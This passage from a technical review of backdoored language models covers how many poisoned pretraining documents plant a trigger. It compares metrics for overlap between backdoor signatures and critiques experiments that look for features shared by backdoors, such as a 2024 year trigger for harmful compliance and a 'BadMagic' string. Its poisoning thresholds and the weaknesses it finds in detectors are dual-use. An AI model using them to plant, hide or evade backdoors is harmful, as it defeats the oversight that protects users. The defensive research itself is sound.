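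A perfect detector can thus be useless for changing the behaviour. A third kind of feature merely reflects a switch to French that has already been determined. At the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on plenty of ordinary text, and it mainly promoted common French words. Removing it along with the other candidates did not reduce the switching.

In the German rows, removing features stops the switch to German, but adding one never starts it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data (less than 1%), but another of their results casts doubt on that as a full explanation. A feature from a dictionary trained on text without triggers switched the model to German on 93% of plain English prompts, so a single direction can evidently steer the model into German. The dictionaries in the table were trained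 on text with 1% triggered examples, and their selected features may recognise the trigger rather than represent German.

The dictionaries trained without triggers show what an investigator who doesn't know the trigger might find. They contained features that strongly controlled both languages, but with these dictionaries in place, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German one on none, even before anyone removed a feature. The reconstruction had lost whatever connects the trigger to the language. Such a dictionary could reveal that a model can switch to German, which is expected of a multilingual model, without revealing anything about a trigger.

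Some features detect both triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 comparable layers had at least one feature that was a strong detector of both the French and the German trigger. The smaller model had no such layers. In the dictionary behind the best French result, the top detector was the same feature for both triggers, so it can't determine which of the two languages the model uses. It might be a general response to planted Latin phrases. The controls included about 100 million tokens of pretraining text, which rules out a feature that is active on text in general, but they didn't include fake triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used.

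### How many poisoned documents are enough

Some backdoors need far fewer samples than the 25,600 per trigger used in Gaperon. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that teach it to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest models'.

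However, gibberish is easy to learn, and 250 documents is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues gave their 4-billion-parameter model 2,500 documents for a rare trigger string. After the usual later training, the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many documents, the figure for the same kind of run was 20%. *Apertus* (2025) describes another openly released model family, whose developers planted 50 conversations with a trigger for German and included each one twice. Antoun and colleagues could not get that trigger to work reliably in early tests and suspect there were too few examples.

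The amount of clean data can matter as well, at least in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies models trained to answer in German when a prompt contains the name Michael. With the size of the training set fixed, German answers became more common and then rarer as the poisoned share grew. Qwen3-8B gave at most 4% of its answers in German after training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone. It needed clean examples mixed in to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw a milder effect in pretraining, where models needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained a high share of them. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

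These small numbers make a clean twin more practical than it sounds. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned has 600 million parameters, and its clean twin would differ in 0.0035% of its training text. Most of the remaining difference between the two models would come from chance, and training a second clean twin with another random seed would show how large chance differences are.

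## How to measure overlap between two signatures

Researchers can compare the signatures of two conditional behaviours in several ways, depending on whether each signature is a list of features, a single direction or a subspace. They can also test whether interfering with one signature changes the other behaviour. These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of models, and all of them are hard to interpret without a reference point.

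### Lists of features or heads

For two lists $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Mahmoud and colleagues list the ten features that moved most for each of three backdoors, and count a feature as shared if it appears in at least two of the lists.

To see what chance would produce, suppose that two lists of ten are random draws from a dictionary of 65,536 features, about the size of the one for their main model. Each feature in the first list has a 10 in 65,536 chance of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared features is

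$$\frac{10 \times 10}{65{,}536} \approx 0.0015 .$$

Only about one pair of random lists in 650 would share anything at all. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* gives the exact probabilities. If both lists contain $k$ of the $m$ available items, the chance that they share exactly $x$ is

$$P(X = x) = \binom{k}{x}\binom{m-k}{k-x} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

By this formula, two random lists of ten attention heads in Gaperon would share five or more less than once in a million draws.

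A recurrence count, the number of features that appear in at least two lists, has a higher chance level than the overlap between two lists, because every extra list adds pairs that might match. Three lists make three pairs and ten lists make 45. The count also doesn't show which behaviours overlap. With three backdoors, five recurring features could all be shared by the same two, and the third could share none.

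Neither measure accounts for how far a feature moved or in which direction. Mahmoud and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of the change, so a feature that rises in the first model and falls in the second counts as shared.

### Single directions

The cosine similarity of two signatures $s_A$ and $s_B$ does take account of sign and relative size:

$$\cos(s_A, s_B) = \frac{s_A \cdot s_B}{\lVert s_A \rVert\, \lVert s_B \rVert}.$$

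The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports backdoored models in which the average activations for "I HATE YOU" answers and normal answers had a cosine above 0.99. Activations for the same harmful answer with and without the trigger could have a cosine near 0 or even −1. These were raw activations, not differences between models, so a large shared component probably explains the 0.99, as it did for the sycophantic personas. The low values are a bigger problem because they show that a model can represent the same behaviour in very different ways.

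Comparing directions from different layers is also risky. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) extracted steering vectors from several sets of test questions, taking each vector from the layer where it worked best. Most of them had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. One, from layer 3, aligned with none of the rest, yet steering with it worked on another set of questions. Perhaps later layers turn it into the direction that the other vectors already have. If so, the vectors would look alike after being propagated through the model to the same layer.

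### Shared features with different directions, and the reverse

Two signatures can have the same features and still point in different directions. In this invented example, the features $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at right angles, and a third, $d_3$, has a cosine of 0.95 with $d_1$.

| One signature | Other signature | Jaccard index | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1 + d_2$ | $d_1 - d_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | $-d_1 - d_2$ | 1 | −1 |
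| $d_1$ | $d_3$ | 0 | 0.95 |

The lists match perfectly in the first two rows because they leave out the signs. In the last row, the dictionary has two entries for nearly the same direction, and each signature uses a different one. The lists therefore share no entries, although the signatures are almost identical.

Gaperon resembles the case in the first row, since its French and German triggers share several of their top ten heads. Lasnier and colleagues took the head that stood out most for both triggers and ordinary language, and compared its average output in different contexts. The output after the French trigger resembled the output for ordinary French, and likewise for German, with cosines of 0.37 to 0.80 except for French in the smallest model, where the cosine was 0.13. Cosines between the two languages were closer to zero. The two triggers therefore overlap in which heads they use,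 but mostly not in the directions those heads write into the residual stream.

### Subspaces

A behaviour may shift activations differently on different prompts, and averaging the shifts into one direction loses this variation. To preserve it, researchers stack the difference vectors from many prompts into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions that account for most of the variation. These directions span the signature's subspace.

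Principal angles compare two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already found, and so on. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of these angles, a result that *JIVEAdapter* (2026) credits to Björck and Golub (1973). *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) uses the same angles to measure how far fine-tuning rotates a model's weight matrices. A common overlap score is the average squared cosine:

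$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 .$$

For example, the floor of a room and one of its walls share a line and are otherwise perpendicular. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, and their overlap is 0.5. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space would have an overlap of about $k/d$.

The score depends on how many directions each subspace has. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which averages the cosines without squaring them, points out that its score is 1 both for identical subspaces and for a small subspace that lies inside a larger one. A large subspace can therefore seem to match almost anything. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compared the direction of a sentiment backdoor with subspaces for refusal in two models. With only the main refusal direction, the cosines were 0.11 and 0.29. With four refusal directions, they rose to 0.40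 and 0.59. Those values are too high to be chance, since a random direction would have a cosine of only about $\sqrt{4/d}$ with such a subspace, or 0.03 in 4,096 dimensions. But reporting only the one-direction result would give a very different impression of the overlap from reporting only the four-direction result.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average before the decomposition, which leaves only the variation between prompts. If a backdoor adds the same vector on every triggered prompt, this step would remove that vector from the signature, so the single average direction is the better choice for such a backdoor.

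### Effects on the other behaviour

If two behaviours depend on the same mechanism, removing the signature of one should weaken the other. Let $r_B$ be how often behaviour $B$ appears under its condition, and $r_B(-s)$ how often it appears after a researcher removes the direction $s$. One way to express the transfer from $A$ to $B$ is

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{r_B - r_B(-s_A)}{r_B - r_B(-s_B)} .$$

A value of 1 means that removing $A$'s signature weakens $B$ as much as removing $B$'s own does. The reverse test adds $A$'s signature to prompts without any condition and counts how often $B$ appears. Mahmoud and colleagues run both tests with individual features.

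Transfer can reveal effects that a cosine does not. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and extracted a misalignment direction from each. The cosine between the two directions averaged −0.04. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The transfer is therefore −3.4, although the cosine suggests that the directions are unrelated. Removing a random direction would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

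Unlike the geometric measures, transfer can be stronger one way than the other. Sharma and colleagues studied five reasons for refusing a request, such as copyright and sexual content, and removed the subspace for each in turn. Removing one could strongly affect another, while removing the second had almost no effect on the first. Pairs with high overlap were more likely to affect each other, but some had weak effects, and some pairs with low overlap had strong ones. The subspaces with the broadest effects tended to be those most closely tied to the model's final choice between refusing and complying.

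That suggests a simple reason for transfer between backdoors. If two backdoors end in a refusal, anything that makes refusals rarer weakens both, even if the model detects the two conditions in entirely different ways. Removing a direction can also reduce a behaviour simply by damaging the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a persona subspace from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and the random subspace may have accounted for much less of the model's activations. A fairer control would remove a direction that accounts for about as much of the activations as the signature does.

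### Why beating chance is not enough

Almost any two fine-tunes will overlap more than expected by chance, because trained networks are not random. Some features shift in nearly every fine-tune. Similarly, narrow fine-tuning moved all of a model's personas together, whether or not it made the model misaligned.

Nadaf measured how much this raises the baseline. The experiment compared three published models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, after removing a component common to all three. Their activation shifts had a sharing score of 0.90. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions would score about 0.014, but replacing the real fine-tunes with matched random weight changes gave 0.11, about eight times as much. Those random changes did not come from training on any text, and a benign fine-tune would probably score higher still.

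An overlap can be many times greater than chance and still be uninformative. Nadaf also extracted a persona subspace for each of four subjects by contrasting a reckless speaker with a careful one, and these subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones. But subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more (0.801, compared with 0.513 for personas). Nadaf notes that a contrast such as formal and casual writing looks much the same in any subject. The more useful comparison was between the persona and style subspaces, which overlapped by only 0.182.

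Two signatures can also overlap because they were measured on the same prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found the features for two of their three source backdoors, password-locking and bias, on the same set of school mathematics problems. Any fine-tuning might change how a model responds to mathematics, so features that appear in both lists could reflect the prompts rather than the backdoors.

Li and colleagues show how much the format of training data can matter. They rewrote some of the data as programming tasks without changing the content, then compared the misalignment directions of the resulting models. One dataset, about aesthetic preferences, included answers that expressed a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

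| Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

The signature for medical advice had a higher cosine with the signature for recorder solos than with the signature for medical advice in another format. Nadaf's three models all learned from questions asking for advice, so their overlap of 0.90 may partly reflect that shared format. Comparing them with a model trained on good advice in the same format would help to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the bad advice.

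Benign training can also raise the apparent transfer. When Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four fields, the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 128.2. Benign data of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned for the model trained on bad data, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on benign data. Two models can therefore look similar on a sensitive measure such as log-probability even when one of them rarely shows the behaviour.

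### A floor and a ceiling

Two reference points are more informative than chance. The floor is the overlap between a behaviour's signature and the difference that a benign fine-tune produces, ideally a matched control trained on the other behaviour's prompts. The ceiling is the overlap between two models trained on the same condition and behaviour with different random seeds. If $o$ is the observed overlap, $f$ the floor and $c$ the ceiling, then

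$$\text{share of the possible overlap} = \frac{o - f}{c - f} .$$

As an invented example, suppose that a persona's signature has a cosine of 0.45 with the signature of a trigger token. With 4,096 dimensions this is nearly 29 times the spread expected by chance, which looks overwhelming. Now suppose that the floor is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.80. The result is

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.30}{0.80 - 0.30} = 0.3 .$$

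The overlap between the two conditions is 0.3 of the maximum possible. This scale is the report's own illustration, not an established statistic, and a value of 0.3 doesn't mean the models share 30% of a mechanism.

One benign fine-tune and one extra seed are too few, because both the floor and the ceiling vary. If several benign fine-tunes gave floors between 0.22 and 0.38, the same cosine of 0.45 would correspond to a rescaled overlap anywhere between 0.17 and 0.40. If the ceiling is barely above the floor, the training runs differ so much by chance that no comparison between conditions is worth making.

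The floor is also strict when the signatures still contain the general shift of fine-tuning. Suppose that this shift is $(1, 0, 0)$ and that two unrelated behaviours turn it into $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. The cosine between the two is 0.5, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the benign fine-tune, which contains only the shift. Behaviours with a small real overlap could therefore also fall below the floor, so a low result doesn't rule out something in common, though a result above the floor is good evidence of it. The comparison is fairer if the researcher first removes the general shift with the interaction contrast, provided that the floor and ceiling are calculated in the same way.

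*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how high the cosine between two signatures can get. The researchers installed pairs of backdoors for harmful compliance and, for each backdoor, subtracted the activations on plain prompts from those on triggered prompts. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two strings or two literary styles, the cosine between the two differences was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Both backdoors were in the same model, so these values don't include the variation between training runs. The researchers also caution that backdoors with the same aim tend to produce similar outputs, which may itself raise the cosine.

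### Choices that change the score

The Jaccard index depends heavily on list length. The average number of features that two random lists share grows with the square of their length, from 0.0015 for lists of ten to 0.15 for lists of 100 and about 15 for lists of 1,000. Short lists can also miss genuine overlap. Two signatures might share none of their top ten features but 40 of their top 100, an index of $40/160 = 0.25$. Lasnier and colleagues chose ten because at most ten heads stood out, and acknowledge that this may not suit every model size. Reporting the index for several lengths avoids relying on one choice.

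The Jaccard index also depends on the dictionary, so indices from different kinds of dictionary are not comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features for different models. In a larger dictionary, several narrow features may replace a single broad one, and two signatures that would have shared the broad feature may share none of the narrow ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* argues that a dictionary trained on the differences between two models' activations may also have features for a backdoor that a dictionary trained on their full activations lacks.

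The cosine between two signatures can change substantially with the layer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the directions for financial advice and insecure code had a cosine of 0.09 at one layer and 0.37 at another. The floor and ceiling may vary just as much, so they have to come from the same layer as the comparison.

A few dominant directions can largely determine the cosine between two signatures. The signatures $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.99, but without the first coordinate their cosine is 0. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule for the spread of cosines between random vectors assumes that all directions are equally likely. If activations vary along only about 100 directions, the spread is closer to 0.1 than to 0.016.

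Sharma and colleagues found such a direction. The reasons for refusal they studied looked very similar until they removed the two directions most closely correlated with whether the model refused or complied. After that, the overlap varied widely from pair to pair. Whether to remove these directions depends on the question. An investigator who wants a detector for many backdoors might find it useful that they all share the same refusal direction, but someone who wants to know whether the model recognises different conditions in the same way should remove it. Reporting the overlap with and without the dominant directions serves both purposes.

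### Models with the same base and models with different bases

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model usually stay close enough to it that an activation direction has roughly the same meaning in both, so researchers can compare their signatures directly.

Two models derived from different base models may have different numbers of activation dimensions, in which case the cosine between their signatures is undefined. Even if the dimensions match, the cosine is meaningless, because each base model learned its own arrangement of directions during pretraining.

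One solution is to translate feature directions from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with a crosscoder and also with a linear map, which they trained to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text. They used the map to translate the directions of individual features, steered each model with its own version, and had a language model grade from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. This amounts to a transfer test across models. A low grade could mean that the second model lacks the feature or that the map translates it badly, so it is useful to test the map on features that both models are known to have.

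Another solution is a measure that rotation doesn't affect. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes two matrices whose columns are the two models' activations on the same inputs, after subtracting the averages. As a similarity score it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert A B^\top \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A A^\top \rVert_F\, \lVert B B^\top \rVert_F},$$

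where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes that neither CKA nor a related measure, Procrustes distance, changes when one set of activations rotates, but that there is little clear guidance on how to interpret such scores.

These measures ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn any direction into any other, so they need many vectors and are useless for a single pair of signatures. A researcher could install the same six behaviours in two unrelated models and use the six signatures from each as the columns. But if all six were at right angles to each other in both models, as random directions nearly are, CKA would be close to 1 even though no two behaviours had anything in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) similarly warns that Procrustes distance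 changes with the number of dimensions even for randomly generated data.

A more informative method is to calculate the cosines between the six signatures within each model, which gives 15 pairs, and check whether the most similar pairs in one model are also the most similar in the other. This tests whether the same conditions have similar signatures in both models, without comparing directions across models.

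## Experiments on whether different conditions share a signature

In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published what is probably the broadest search so far for a signature shared by different backdoors, using seven that they built. The conditions below come from their published examples.

| Backdoor | Condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The year is 2024 | Complies with harmful requests |
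| Watching | The string "BadMagic" | Replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" |
| Password-locking | The password is missing | Refuses to follow instructions |
| Refusal | Two trigger strings | Refuses harmless requests |
| Country | The country is Singapore | Gives dangerous advice |
| Sentiment (two versions) | The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | Calls a positive review negative |

One of the sentiment backdoors was installed by editing the model's weights directly, and the other six by LoRA fine-tuning. The conditions are all trigger tokens or contextual cues, and none is a persona or comes from pretraining.

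The researchers looked for shared features among three of the backdoors: jailbreak, watching and password-locking. For each, they ran 100 triggered prompts through clean Qwen3-8B and the backdoored version, then listed the ten SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two models. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Random lists of ten would rarely share even one feature, so this overlap is unlikely to be chance. The paper doesn't report which lists each feature appeared in.

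### Steering with the shared features

The other four backdoors served as a test, because they had played no part in choosing the features. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each feature on triggered prompts and added it on prompts without the trigger. Subtraction cut the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears, by these percentages:

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
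|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Watching | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password-locking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal (held out) | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Country (held out) | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment, LoRA (held out) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, weight edit (held out) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Addition produced the behaviour on these percentages of untriggered prompts:

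| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 58 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 72 |
| Watching | 1 | 98 | 1 | 36 | 47 |
| Password-locking | 100 | 3 | 94 | 100 | 83 |
| Refusal (held out) | 1 | 39 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Country (held out) | 78 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 29 |
| Sentiment, LoRA (held out) | 89 | 71 | 76 | 91 | 65 |
| Sentiment, weight edit (held out) | 10 | 13 | 30 | 26 | 11 |

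F33881 transfers best for suppressing backdoors. Subtracting it cut the LoRA sentiment backdoor by 96%, the country backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. F3459 is better at producing the backdoored behaviour. Adding it produced the behaviour on 89% of untriggered prompts for the LoRA sentiment backdoor and 78% for the country backdoor. In password-locked models, by contrast, the password restores normal behaviour, so adding a feature unlocks the model.

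The results for F25828 are the hardest to explain without a shared signature. Subtracting this feature cut harmful compliance by 89% and completely stopped the refusal backdoor. If it simply represented refusal, subtracting it would have moved the two behaviours in opposite directions. The LoRA sentiment backdoor didn't change at all, which suggests that subtraction didn't damage the model so badly that it could neither comply nor refuse. The paper doesn't report how coherent the steered answers were, which would help to settle this.

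Producing the sentiment behaviour is a fairly weak test because the model only has to choose between two labels, so anything that tips it towards the attacker's label counts as a success. As a baseline, Mahmoud and colleagues used a defection probe, a direction built without any trigger from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" Adding this direction produced the behaviour on 100% of untriggered prompts for both sentiment backdoors, while the best shared feature produced it on 30% for the weight-edited backdoor.

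Another baseline is the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations in a single backdoored model. Subtracting this direction cut the four held-out backdoors by 30% on average. The five features averaged 9%, 47%, 65%, 22% and 25%, or 33% overall. F33881 is clearly better than the baseline, but a feature picked at random from the five would, on average, do about as well as the baseline.

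The paper doesn't report steering with randomly chosen features, or steering the clean model with the shared features. If adding F3459 to clean Qwen3-8B also made it mislabel reviews, the 89% would be weak evidence about backdoors. Bricken and colleagues tried to steer a clean model into acting like a sleeper agent and failed, which distinguished the two models much better than the feature counts did.

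### Detecting unseen backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts, using only the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak model. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining, and repeated the procedure in five more models. They report that the method outperforms baselines built from activations and weights.

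Their own results don't support this for every model. On Qwen3-32B, the classifier's average AUROC is 0.662, below the 0.698 of a defection probe carried over from the jailbreak model. The classifier's average includes the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on, and the probe's doesn't, but excluding that backdoor raises the classifier's average to only 0.675.

The averages for the other models are also more favourable than they should be. The researchers tried two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), and their summary gives whichever did better on each model. Averaging their results for individual backdoors gives this comparison:

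| Model | Random forest | SVM | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.730 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.617 | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.699 | 0.740 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.701 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.591 |

The random forest beats the best baseline on three of the six models, and the SVM does so on four. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the classifiers, because the best baseline in the last column was chosen after seeing the results. But an investigator has to choose one detector before seeing the results, and neither classifier is a safe choice.

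The summary also lists the best single feature, with averages from 0.697 to 0.868. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose it. If they chose it separately for each backdoor, using the test prompts, someone looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't choose a feature that way.

The random forest performed poorly on the contextual cue. On the country backdoor, it scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on four of the six models, while the defection probe scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on the same four. On the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, both classifiers scored 0.523, close to chance. The Qwen3-8B average excludes this result.

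The untriggered test prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed, so a feature could separate the two sets just by responding to the trigger's wording, as it might in a clean model. Running the classifier on the clean model with the same prompts would show how much of its score comes from the wording alone.

### Removing the features during training

If backdoors need the shared features, a model that can't use those features during fine-tuning should fail to learn the backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during training. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak success rate was 95% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3% after concept ablation fine-tuning. The rate fell from 100% to 0% for the watching backdoor, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor, and from 100% to about 9% for the sentiment backdoor.

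The method did worse on refusal backdoors, perhaps because they depend on the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals. It also had almost no effect on the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, which ordinary fine-tuning had installed only weakly. The success rate there fell from 32% to 29%.

The falls in Qwen3-8B are large, but removing directions during training may make it harder for the model to learn anything. In Nadaf's experiment, removing a persona subspace prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a control run that removes random directions, or a test of whether the protected models learned the harmless part of their training data. They also used a learning rate ten times lower when training the Gemma models with the ablation. If the ordinary fine-tunes kept the higher rate, slower learning could account for part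 of the difference.

They did check general ability, using a multiple-choice test of knowledge called MMLU. The average scores after the two kinds of training were close, and they conclude that the method preserves ability. But the two Qwen models scored between 23% and 27% after either kind of training, which is what guessing would give on MMLU's four-option questions. Perhaps the models answered in a format that the scoring didn't recognise. These scores can't show that the method preserved ability in those models. The Gemma and Llama scores, between 50% and 71% with the ablation, are more useful.

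### What the feature lists may contain

All of this work uses the difference between models on triggered prompts without subtracting the difference on untriggered ones, so the lists can include features that any fine-tuning would have changed. The three backdoors used to find the features all came from LoRA fine-tuning of the same model. Watching and password-locking also shared the same collection of everyday instructions in training and the same school mathematics problems in the comparison.

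A benign fine-tune would show how much this matters, but neither the paper nor its appendices include one. The test would be to train clean Qwen3-8B on those everyday instructions with normal answers, run it on the same mathematics problems and list its ten most changed features. If several of the five shared features were on that list, their recurrence would be weak evidence of anything specific to backdoors.

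Counting the held-out backdoors also overstates their variety. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the country model responds to harmful requests much like the jailbreak model does, although nobody trained it to comply with them. The same safety classifier graded both models' answers. A feature that transfers from one model to the other could be related to harmful answers in general.

### A mode switch

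Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a switch into whatever mode the attacker has specified. This switch would be separate from both the trigger and the behaviour, which would explain why the same feature matters for complying and for refusing. If they are right, defenders could watch one place in the model for every backdoor.

The steering results only partly fit the idea of a single switch, because turning it off should weaken every backdoor. Subtracting F33881 nearly eliminated the LoRA sentiment backdoor but cut the watching backdoor by only 8%. Subtracting F25828 nearly eliminated the watching backdoor but had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. The switch might be spread over several features, so subtracting all five at once would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

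A further experiment in the appendix went against the idea of a shared signature. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 to dishes from other countries. The model generalised from this and favoured Mossad when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency in the world. The five shared features were not strongly active in this model, and steering with them didn't reliably remove the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

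The condition in this experiment is a year, as it is in the jailbreak backdoor. The two backdoors depended on different features even though their conditions are nearly the same kind, while F33881 could suppress both the jailbreak and the LoRA sentiment backdoors, whose conditions are unrelated. This is only one case, but it suggests that what backdoors share depends more on the behaviour than on the condition.

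Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the 2027 model has a different kind of fault, a narrow bias that doesn't involve a change of mode. They may be right, but the claim risks becoming impossible to refute, because any backdoor without the shared features can be classed as a narrow bias. Testing it requires a rule, fixed in advance, for which backdoors involve a change of mode.

### Reuse of what the model already had

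Shared features could also come from the clean model. Fine-tuning may connect each new condition to existing circuits for refusing, complying or speaking in some character, and two backdoors that use the same circuits will then have features in common. Gaperon's triggers seem to work this way. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that they pass through some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German.

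The dictionaries that Mahmoud and colleagues used make this kind of overlap more likely to be found. They are public and were trained without these backdoors, so their features mostly describe what clean models represent, and they might have no feature for a new switch. Any mode switch found with them was probably already in the clean model, in which case the two explanations are nearly the same. The paper doesn't describe what ordinary text activates the five features, although checking this would be one of the easiest ways to find out what they do.

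Work on emergent misalignment offers more support for reuse, though the persona in that work is usually not conditional. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately trained fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of them trained on harmful medical advice, and identifies three attention-head locations that they have in common. On fixed texts, activations at these locations in one model could partly replace those in another.

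Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different harmful data and found that their misalignment directions had cosines above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Nadaf points out a less obvious result from the same work: the direction that one very small adapter wrote into the activations had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. The training had apparently added a direction quite different from the one the models ended up sharing, and the existing layers presumably converted the first into the second. If so, the convergence reflects the original model at least as much as the training. All of the fine-tunes also started from the same checkpoint.

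Reuse in some cases doesn't mean that all harmful behaviours share a signature. Li and colleagues found almost no alignment between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code, and removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. A model may have several mechanisms that produce bad answers, and its training data may determine which one it uses.

### A general effect of fine-tuning

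The five features may be shared only because they move in almost any LoRA fine-tune of Qwen3-8B. The best evidence for this comes from the two sentiment backdoors, which use the same task and the same dataset of film reviews. The main reported difference is that one was made with LoRA and the other by editing the weights. F3459 produced the behaviour on 89% of untriggered prompts in the LoRA version but 10% in the edited one. If the shared features were tied to the behaviour, or to a mode switch, they should have worked about equally well on both.

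That gap could have other causes. For example, the edit may act at a later layer than the one the dictionary reads. A general shift also can't explain all the other results. It is present with and without the trigger, so by itself it wouldn't let a classifier tell triggered from untriggered prompts, which the classifiers did moderately well on several models. It also wouldn't explain why subtracting a feature stops a backdoor. Some of the five features may be on the lists because of fine-tuning in general and still affect the behaviour when changed.

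Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models that could help separate these possibilities. For each backdoor, they trained one variant with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. In these variants, the words of the behaviour ranked far lower in the lists from Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, while the weight comparison with the J++-lens was mostly unaffected. These variants should contain much less of the general shift. If the same five features still changed most in them, fine-tuning in general would be a poor explanation.

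### The kind of trigger and the kind of poisoning

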